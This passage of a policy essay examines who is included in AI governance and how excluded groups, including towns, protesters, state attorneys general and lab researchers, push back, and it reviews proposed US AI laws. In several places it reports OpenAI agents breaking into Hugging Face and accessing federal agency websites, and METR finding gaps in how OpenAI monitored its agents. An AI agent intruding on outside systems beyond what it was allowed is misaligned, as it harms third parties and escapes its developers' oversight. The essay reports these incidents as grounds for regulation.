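| Governments outside the US and China | They depend on foreign companies for access and expertise | Bletchley: 26, including the host. White House: no | Yes, though they lack experts | They signed a declaration, with no power over releases |
| Critics who want development slowed or stopped | Labs are building systems they cannot control | White House: some executives, no campaigners | Executives could | No, Trump ruled out limits that day |

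Inviting some members of a group can still leave others out. Chinasa Okolo, a Brookings Institution researcher who attended the Bletchley summit, said that the main discussions left out the harm AI does to data labelers. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reports that the guests included the open-source developers EleutherAI and Hugging Face, but that academics worried President Biden's executive order, issued the same week, favored large companies over such developers.

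Governments are unusual because they can attend as equals and still depend on the companies. The EU cybersecurity agency's long wait for Anthropic's model shows that a government's status may count for little when a company controls access.

The seating at Trump's White House AI luncheon is also hard to interpret. The Straits Times' *How seating at Trump’s AI luncheon reveals who has the President’s ear* notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for a slowdown, sat far from the president. But Elon Musk, who had also wanted safety measures to catch up, sat next to Trump. The timing is better evidence, because Trump had promised earlier that day to "never stifle the growth" of AI, so guests who favored a slowdown arrived after he had rejected it.

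### Where their aims conflict

Signatories of the 2023 open letter called the danger that AI might destroy humanity remote and speculative. They wanted Sunak to address the harm to people who had been fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled by a lender. Many critics who want development slowed worry most about the danger that the letter played down. Their case has grown stronger since the letter. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company later disclosed that they had also accessed the websites of three US federal agencies, The New Indian Express reported. Those incidents make loss of control much less speculative, but they don't reduce the harm to workers whom software has already dismissed.

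Rights advocates also disagree with one another. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, feared that attention to future risks would distract from present ones. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, doubted that regulation should start from risks at all. She was suspicious of how readily companies had accepted that approach, and preferred to start from the rights of the people affected.

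Open-source developers want to publish their models' weights, which independent researchers can then study without a lab's permission. People who want governments to be able to halt a dangerous model have good reason to object, because nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them.

Opponents of data centers may also disagree about what would satisfy them. After the lunch, one campaigner called on leaders to reject superintelligence and halt the largest data centers, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Neighbors who mainly object to their electricity bills might drop their opposition in exchange for a discount, but that would do nothing for a campaigner who fears the technology itself. Trump suggested that continued opposition could force data centers overseas, which would shift the strain on water and power to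 other communities.

A single seat for "civil society" therefore lets the host choose which side of these disputes to hear. Separate seats for groups with conflicting aims would be fairer, especially if each group picked its own representative. Even then, an organization may speak about people it has never consulted. In *Regulating AI without the people*, Alrawi (2025) describes Franciska Manuputty, a single mother in the Netherlands who had to repay €30,000 after the tax authorities' algorithm wrongly flagged her for fraud. Alrawi argues that people like Manuputty had hardly any part in making the EU AI Act, which was supposed to protect them.

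### When a small room is justified

Hosts have practical reasons to limit numbers. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the Bletchley summit, expected about 100 guests because the venue was small and the organizers wanted a tight focus, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). But he planned to divide the places among ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. Lack of space does not explain the White House guest list, because a table for 34 that had room for three technology investors could also have included a union leader and an independent researcher.

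Security would be a better reason if the host could show that the discussion involved dangerous details and that everyone present needed them. For example, officials discussing how a model breaks into a power grid should keep the technique secret, but they could still include an outside researcher with a security clearance and publish the parts of their decision that would not help an attacker. Nothing public suggests the White House lunch needed such secrecy, and Trump posted the seating chart and the accord on social media.

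Others argue that wide consultation takes too long. The day before the lunch, Johnson said that heavy regulation would make the United States "lose the race to China". To justify excluding outsiders on this ground, a host would need to compare similar agreements made with and without them, and find out who caused any delay. The available cases are a poor match. The accord, a page of general promises, took about a week from Mark Zuckerberg's first idea to the signatures. The EU code, which had to explain how to comply with a law, took ten months and missed its deadline of 2 May 2025.

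There is some evidence from the European standards committee against blaming outsiders for delays. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a dispute over an international standard for managing AI delayed part of the committee's work by more than a year. Large American technology companies had pushed for that standard, although it did not fit the AI Act. Some of the people interviewed suspected that the companies wanted the delay because they preferred to settle the rules in international bodies where they had even more influence.

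## How the people left out respond, and with what effect

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people let down by an organization can press it to change, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. An organization pays more attention to complaints from people who might leave, but if the most demanding people leave first, few remain who will complain. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose faults persisted partly because the customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks.

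People who live beside a planned data center can hardly leave, so they rely on voicing their objections. A lab's researchers can object or quit, and a government that buys the lab's models can object or stop buying them. It is often hard to tell whether a response worked, because a company may have been about to change course anyway. The evidence is strongest when someone with the power to grant a demand did so soon after the response and had no other obvious reason to.

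### Towns against data centers

In February 2026 the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously to stop a data center less than two weeks after the plan became public. More than 300 people had crowded into a room built for 80. The council removed data centers from the permitted uses of the site and restored a planned public park (Jefferson Public Radio, *Inside the Box*, 2026). The residents can take most of the credit, because the council had the power to refuse and acted quickly. But the building would have covered only 27,000 square feet, far less than the largest data centers.

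In Saline, Michigan, by contrast, residents voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). The project is now the Stargate Michigan campus for Oracle and OpenAI. Satellite images in Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time in More* (2026) show that work on its third building started in October.

Two organizations count such cases nationally. Data Center Watch, run by an analyst at the firm 10a Labs, includes projects that local opposition only delayed. It published its first-quarter figures in *Q1 2026* (2026), and Tom's Hardware reported its second-quarter figures in *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts more strictly. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) studies 46 large AI projects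 for the company, and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's latest quarterly figures.

| Period | Projects | Announced investment | What counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled | Fortune |
| January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed | Tom's Hardware |
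| July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped | McLaren |
| January 2024–May 2026 | 46 | $137–172 billion | Large AI projects canceled, withdrawn or stalled | Gutierrez |

The last quarterly figure leaves out delays, so the drop from 75 to 16 does not mean that opposition faded. Johnson (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* that Relae's count of stopped projects rose from seven in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 a year later. The dollar figures are also less reliable than they look, because they add up announced plans and companies announce far more than they build.

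Delays are the hardest cases to attribute to opponents. Up to half of the data centers due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Relae's third-quarter count is firmer evidence of opponents' influence. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects, and zoning bans stopped four more. Developers withdrew the other five, possibly for several reasons.

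Gutierrez left out projects that failed for other reasons, such as trouble connecting to the grid, but makes no causal claims. Six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in early 2026 add up to more than the total of 46, so some of these figures must come from a wider count.

In the same study, the communities that succeeded were close to the American average, though slightly whiter and with modestly higher incomes. Poorer and more racially diverse communities were almost absent from this group, although they are the most exposed to pollution and other environmental burdens. The study does not establish whether they objected and lost or never had the means to object. Either way, a developer that one town rejects has a reason to try another that is less able to refuse.

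National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Some in the industry doubt that opposition to data centers is local. Energy commentators have accused national environmental funders of paying for it, and a developer in Utah claimed that opponents had arrived by bus. Outside money may well help some groups, but it cannot easily explain the election results.

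Many of the measures in those votes apply only to data centers above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun* therefore goes too far when it describes the votes as a verdict on whether people wanted data centers.

### Moratoriums and what they leave standing

New York imposed the first statewide pause on 14 July 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the state environmental agency from processing most incomplete permit applications for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year, while officials study the centers' effects. It does not cover local permits and exempts centers used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care, according to National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

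Opponents of data centers deserve a good part of the credit for New York's statewide moratorium, since the legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium five weeks earlier. That bill would cover data centers of 20 megawatts or more, and Governor Hochul has until the end of the year to decide on it (WXXI News, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). Maine's lawmakers passed a moratorium in the spring, but their governor vetoed it (Coen, *New York Enacting Nation’s First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Texas ordered a pause in August pending a state audit.

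The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to stop taking new data center applications for 12 months, ServerNews reports. The decision is more surprising because the county has 245 data centers built or under construction and expects the industry to supply $1.3 billion in 2027, 40 percent of its revenue. In late October, Amazon dropped a large project there because county officials opposed it.

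This opposition has not stopped the building boom. Developers started 8.4 gigawatts of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, 28 percent less than in the spring but 55 percent more than a year before, and October was the second-biggest month on record. The 15 stopped projects in Gutierrez's study that disclosed their capacity total about 8.2 gigawatts. The other 31 gave no figure, so the true total is higher, but developers may have started as much capacity in one slow quarter as opponents stopped in more than two years.

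The pauses could have more effect later. By Cleanview's count, nine states, which together have 41 percent of the country's planned data center capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. The consultancy ABI Research expects most centers already under construction to go ahead and new ones to move to remote sites with their own power, to federal land, or to places such as Canada and the Gulf (*2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction*, 2026).

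It also expects capital to concentrate in the largest cloud companies and a few rich developers. National Law Review adds that existing data centers may command higher rents once new ones are harder to build. The neighbors may get the quiet and lower bills they asked for while making Amazon and Google more powerful. They also gain no say over which models a company trains or who may use them. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), treats the protests and the unease about restricted models as symptoms of the same failure to share power. They may share that cause, but a town council's power over building permits lets it address only the complaints about data centers.

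### Marches and open letters

Protesters at the labs demand much more, with much less leverage. In July 2026 hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Hunter's *Photos* (2026). On 17 September dozens marched to demand a pause in developing more powerful systems and a global treaty to limit them. They also asked the city to declare an AI state of emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

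About two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters on 20 October, at one of many rallies that the nonprofit Irreplaceable organized in 50 American cities and college campuses. Climate activists, civil-rights leaders and union leaders had launched Irreplaceable in August. The protesters wanted a freeze on AI development until Congress and the public could set rules (KQED, 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters*). Two groups, one of which included former lab researchers, rallied at Anthropic's headquarters when its shares began trading on 19 November, and police arrested four people (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*).

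No lab has announced a pause in response to the marches. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits on training in November, which is a step towards what the marchers wanted. But by then OpenAI had disclosed a series of incidents with its own agents, and senior researchers had resigned or publicly warned of the danger, so the marches were at most one influence among several. Labs also don't need protesters' permission to continue. In New Brunswick, a crowd of similar size to July's march won in one evening because it was addressing elected officials with a vote on the agenda.

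Open letters have the same weakness. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading lab agreed to the pause, and Musk announced his own lab, xAI, that July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as a correction to the letter rather than a concession.

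The letter made the idea of a pause familiar, and protesters still demand one. The letter's effect on later policy is nearly impossible to measure because ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

### Eight states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have more power than marchers, though none was on the guest list for the White House lunch. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves or others, while the company told the public it was safe.

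The states sued under consumer-protection law, so they did not have to wait for a federal AI statute, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis point out in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026). The states want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims. Some also want OpenAI to delete personal data it allegedly collected from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

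Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. This demand goes well beyond consumer protection. If a court agreed to it, a judge in Iowa or Montana could gain a power over frontier research that the White House has declined to take. The restriction will probably be much harder to win than an order about advertising, because the states have to connect research inside the lab to the deception of consumers.

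OpenAI replies that it has built age-specific protections that many rivals lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that policy should cover the whole industry. It launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards, in August 2026, two months after Florida became the first state to sue. Florida's suit may have hastened the launch, but the eight states' suits cannot have caused it because they were not filed until October. Private plaintiffs had also filed many suits, and each gave the company a reason to act.

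The courts have not yet decided the eight cases. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety after similar pressure from states, a precedent that should worry OpenAI. Newsroom America reports that the same legal approach won $942 million from Meta, though the two figures may cover different cases. The action against OpenAI starts with far fewer attorneys general than the 42 who took part in the litigation against Meta in 2023.

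### Resignations and dismissals

Labs can ignore outside protesters more easily than their own employees. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The employees deserve most of the credit, because Google had wanted the work and needed the people who objected to it. However, Google removed the pledge about weapons in February 2025.

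The departures of autumn 2026 have brought more attention than change. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public interest in the danger surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026).

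By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

The resignations may not have led to the White House accord, which both companies signed at the end of September. The idea for the accord reportedly came from Mark Zuckerberg, and its text includes no new channel for employees to raise warnings.

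On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, AP reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

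Much of the dispute concerns METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models and was reviewing OpenAI's safeguards. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

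Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator information it needed. A company has legitimate secrets, such as its model weights and its customers' data, and staff are not entitled to disclose everything to an evaluator. But an outside check is much less useful if the company alone decides what its employees may tell the evaluator and can dismiss them for a misjudgment. Whichever account is right, the three researchers' former colleagues now have a strong reason to tell the next evaluator less.

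Despite the dismissals, METR's review came out later that month. METR found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

### Leaving the labs

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) the day before OpenAI announced the dismissals. The San Francisco marchers had made the same appeal to lab employees in September. Labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so losing many of them would hurt.

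Hirschman's railway example suggests the danger in this advice. If everyone who cares most about safety leaves, the labs will train the same models with fewer people inside to object and nobody to tell an evaluator where to look. The advice makes more sense if objectors have little influence, or if their presence mainly reassures the public. The dismissals strengthened the case for leaving within a day. There is no good evidence yet of how many people followed Bengio's advice. Coxon had already left in September and Robinson by early October, so neither departure was a response to it.

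Governments have a slower form of exit, which is paying for their own models. In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry selected five teams, including ones led by Naver, SK Telecom and LG, to develop national models with public support. A month later, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open model trained on a public supercomputer. The European Commission now plans seven "gigafactories", large computing centers for AI, costing about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

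The Korean and Swiss projects came before the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, and the Commission had announced its gigafactories in February 2025. Governments already wanted their own industries, less dependence on foreign suppliers and models that worked well in their own languages. The order gave them a vivid new argument, but it is unknown how much extra money it has produced.

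A government that replaces Anthropic with a national AI developer also remains partly dependent on the United States. Nobody in Washington can switch off a model whose weights sit on a Swiss computer, but that computer runs on Nvidia chips, which are subject to American export rules.

### Firms that choose Chinese models

Companies can leave much faster by downloading a Chinese open-weight model. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American firms that had done so, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years.

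According to the report itself, firms choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, gave similar reasons in October 2025, eight months before the June cut-off, when he described Alibaba's Qwen as very good, fast and cheap. Airbnb is also an American company that could buy OpenAI's or Anthropic's public models at any time. The evidence suggests that these firms are responding to price and convenience rather than exclusion.

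Exclusion may matter more elsewhere. A foreign security firm that cannot get a restricted American model cannot compare its price with that of an alternative. Since the June shutdown, even American firms have known that they can lose a rented model within hours but keep one they have downloaded. No survey has yet separated price from access as a motive, and a firm may have both.

Firms that left to save money probably did not seek a political effect, but they have had one. The House chairs also recommend building up American open models, which open-source developers had wanted for years. The chairs' reason is competition with China, and a complaint from the developers alone might not have persuaded them.

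### How the companies push back

The data center industry has begun to concede one of its opponents' main points. Across the seven disputes that Gutierrez studied in depth, people complained most consistently about secrecy, including non-disclosure agreements and developers who hid which company would use the site. According to Clark (2026), in *After Playing the Villain in the Midterms, Data Center Operators Regroup*, Salute, which provides services to data centers, gathered industry figures in New York the day after the November elections and urged them to talk to their neighbors and stop hiding behind such agreements. Given the timing, voters can take credit for the advice, but whether developers will follow it is not yet known.

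Salute's own survey suggests that the industry has not yet won over local communities. Although 76 percent of American data center executives rated their trust with those communities as high, 84 percent of operators had felt the effects of opposition. Among Americans overall, 41 percent would support a new AI data center in their region and 27 percent would oppose one. Support rose to 48 percent when the question presented the building as competition with China, an argument the industry favors. A Gallup poll in May had found a majority opposed to AI data centers in their area, so the results depend on how the question is worded.

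Many companies now also propose to offset neighbors' electricity bills or to build their own power plants. These plants have caused new disputes because they often burn gas. Tom's Hardware reports that 59 unpermitted turbines at Elon Musk's Colossus 2 released thousands of tons of pollutants into mainly Black communities in Mississippi.

Other companies have warned that restrictions would cause economic harm. Tech:NYC, which represents Meta and Google among others, argued that New York's pause would send investment elsewhere. A plumbers' and pipefitters' union also objected, complaining that the pause "kills good-paying union jobs".

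Salute's chief executive put spending on political advertisements about AI data centers during the campaign at roughly $172 million, almost none of it on ads favorable to the industry. The labs and their investors have spent on candidates instead. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its stated aim is to prevent a patchwork of state laws that would slow American innovation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's bill on frontier AI safety.

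In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. It said that opponents of AI safeguards were receiving large sums and that it did not want to stay on the sidelines. Critics of the labs may welcome the donation, but it means that AI companies now fund both sides of the debate over regulating them.

OpenAI's subpoenas caused more anger than any advertisement. In 2025, while defending against Musk's lawsuit over its corporate restructuring, the company demanded documents from several nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's AI safety law, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served the papers at his home. OpenAI sought his private messages about that law, among other things.

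Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode denied that Musk was funding it. A party to a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying apparently independent groups, but messages about a state bill have little to do with that question. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly wrote that "this doesn't seem great". Calvin kept criticizing the company. The effect on groups that decided to stay quiet is harder to see. Even an unsuccessful subpoena makes a charity with two employees spend time and legal fees that OpenAI would hardly notice.

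### Taking part or refusing

Critics who are invited to take part have to decide whether to accept, and *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) gives them reasons to hesitate. It argues that much criticism of AI responds to "decoys", subjects that seem to offer accountability but distract from how a small group of companies and investors gathers money, chips and influence. The decoys include debates over AI safety, the details of regulation and the claim that AI is inevitable. Some decoys are deliberate, but well-meaning critics create others.

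Their argument applies to consultation. When a company invites a community to help design an AI system, the participants discuss how the system should work, but not whether anyone should build it, who will own it or where the profits will go. Their participation makes the project look inevitable and accepted without giving them a say in these larger decisions. Regulation can have a similar result. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and the paper points out that established firms often gain from rules they help to write, because newcomers struggle to comply.

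Vertesi and colleagues would focus on enforcing antitrust law, raising capital gains taxes and closing tax loopholes. They prefer the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how dominant "gatekeeper" companies deal with others, to its AI Act, which often lets firms assess their own systems.

The campaign against data centers supports Vertesi and colleagues' argument in one respect, since residents won limits on new buildings and the owners of existing ones may profit. But it is hard to tell what would count against the argument. On their account, companies keep their power if they reject a demand and absorb their critics if they accept it. Even attention to suicides that involved chatbots, which they call a morally urgent issue, serves the industry in their view. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not compare cases in which critics took part with similar cases in which critics refused.

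People who work with the labs can point to specific gains. OpenAI extended its monitoring after METR's researchers, with the company's cooperation, found gaps in it. METR could not have found them if it had boycotted OpenAI. Google employees ended a military contract from inside the company.

These gains are real, but they mostly affect how a lab does its work. None of them gave outsiders the power to make a decision for the company, and Google later dropped its promise about weapons. The two sides also have partly different concerns. Helping METR find the next gap makes sense for someone who mainly fears that a model will escape its developers' control. But better monitoring inside a few companies does little for someone who objects to those companies holding so much power, and that person might achieve more by supporting an antitrust case.

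Taking part is also less of a trap when participants can enforce what they win. IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer makes binding promises to a town about pollution, investment or jobs. It admits that these agreements depend heavily on the community's bargaining power. A town has some bargaining power if it can still refuse the developer a permit, as does an evaluator if it can publish its findings without the lab's consent.

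## Replacing intermediaries with public authorities

New Brunswick's council could stop a data center because it already had the legal power to refuse one. No American statute gives a public body similar power over the release of a frontier model. Several proposals would create that power, and others would have governments own some of the computers that labs now rent or build. The proposals differ in how much work they would take away from companies. An agency might test models itself, or leave the testing to companies and decide only what happens next.

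### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, leaves the most work with private firms. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), developers would publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the reviewers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic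 risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A summary from Trahan's office (2026) puts the civil penalty at up to $1 million per violation per day.

The government would therefore help decide who may audit a lab, and a lab that broke the rules could face fines. The White House accord provides for neither. But the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, Transformer reports, so officials could find it hard to act against a lab that follows its own weak safety plan. The bill also includes little detail about the regulator. A LessWrong post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the July text created the under secretary's post in one line of the definitions. That official would have to write the rules for safety plans, license and supervise the reviewers, and define when a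 modified model needs new scrutiny. Congress would have to fund the engineers and lawyers for this work.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they would no longer make the final decision on whether their own products are ready. Schiff argued in October that voluntary restraint fails because a careful company falls behind its rivals (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). A rule that applies to every lab removes much of that disadvantage, at least within the United States.

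However, approval at release comes too late for some dangers. In July, an OpenAI agent using an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A regulator that reviewed models only at release could not have prevented the break-in.

The SAFE AI Act draft is better suited to such cases because it would place government evaluators inside the companies, according to Transformer. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, also lists civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Two Democrats and one Republican back the draft.

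Liability would help people whom the other checks miss. A fine goes to the government, but a liability rule could let a company like Hugging Face recover its losses even though it was never the lab's customer. Such a rule would apply only after the harm, and a small victim would still have to afford the lawsuit. The rule will also be difficult to draft. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized another federal blueprint for stating liability as a single principle without saying how to turn it into a workable standard.

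| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before release | No general requirement, but an emergency power to suspend or restrict | Yes | No general requirement reported, but an emergency power to stop a model |
| Government evaluators inside labs | No, licensed private bodies review the labs | None reported, though Schiff has called for independent monitors there | Yes |
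| Liability | Civil penalties | None reported | Civil penalties, and liability to third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The position in the last row has changed a lot since the summer. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. A summary that Trahan published on 19 November describes a proposal that would override only weaker state laws, but the bill text had not been published a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Senate negotiators had also considered a draft that would override state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

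Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, argues that differing state rules cost smaller businesses most, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His point is fair for AI law in general but weak for frontier models, because the main duties in the state laws fall on a handful of very large developers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to an earlier plan to override state law for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered that plan the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the override made it harmful on balance.

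### Other federal plans

The American AI Security Act, introduced in Congress on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release for their ability to assist cyberattacks or help make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the lab would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the lab could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

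The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI systems to be slowed or shut down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast points out, so on its face it may not cover the breach that prompted it.

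Neither bill affects the ownership ties between cloud companies and labs, but Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would. It would bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and would make cross-shareholdings illegal. Amazon would presumably have to give up either its data centers or its own models, and sell its shares in Anthropic. A company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years, and would have to give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

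This is the only one of these plans that addresses both conflicts of interest and the exclusion of workers. It is also the furthest from becoming law. Jayapal has published a framework, not a bill, and it does not define "AI company". If Congress voted on individual companies, those companies would have a strong reason to lobby its members and pay for their campaigns.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose creating a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently banning superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Companies would suspend advanced work until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. People who want development stopped would get much of what they have asked for. The department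 would still need a way to measure whether a model met the definition of superintelligence, and the labs currently know most about how to do that.

### What state law requires now

California's frontier law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. It requires nothing until January 2027, and the annual independent audits in Illinois begin only in 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*.

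SB 53 lets companies set their own safety standards and design their own safety measures, but gives the government some means of checking what they claim. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. The public gets documents that it could not demand under the White House accord, and the state attorney general can seek penalties if a company violates the law.

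Narrow definitions of "frontier model" and "safety incident" weaken the law. It applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so developers appear to have no duty under it to publish reports on most of the Claude models released in 2026. State law also generally counts a safety incident only if actual harm occurs, such as death, injury or loss of property (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" (Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026)). California's first year of reporting may therefore have missed some of the incidents its officials most wanted to know about.

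The experts' recommendations, published on 18 November, would go much further. The state would set minimum standards, could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). Companies would report quarterly how much computing power they devote to AI doing AI research. Most incident reports would be due within two days instead of 15 (Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, expects companies to sue, arguing that it violates free speech and due process and reaches beyond California's borders.

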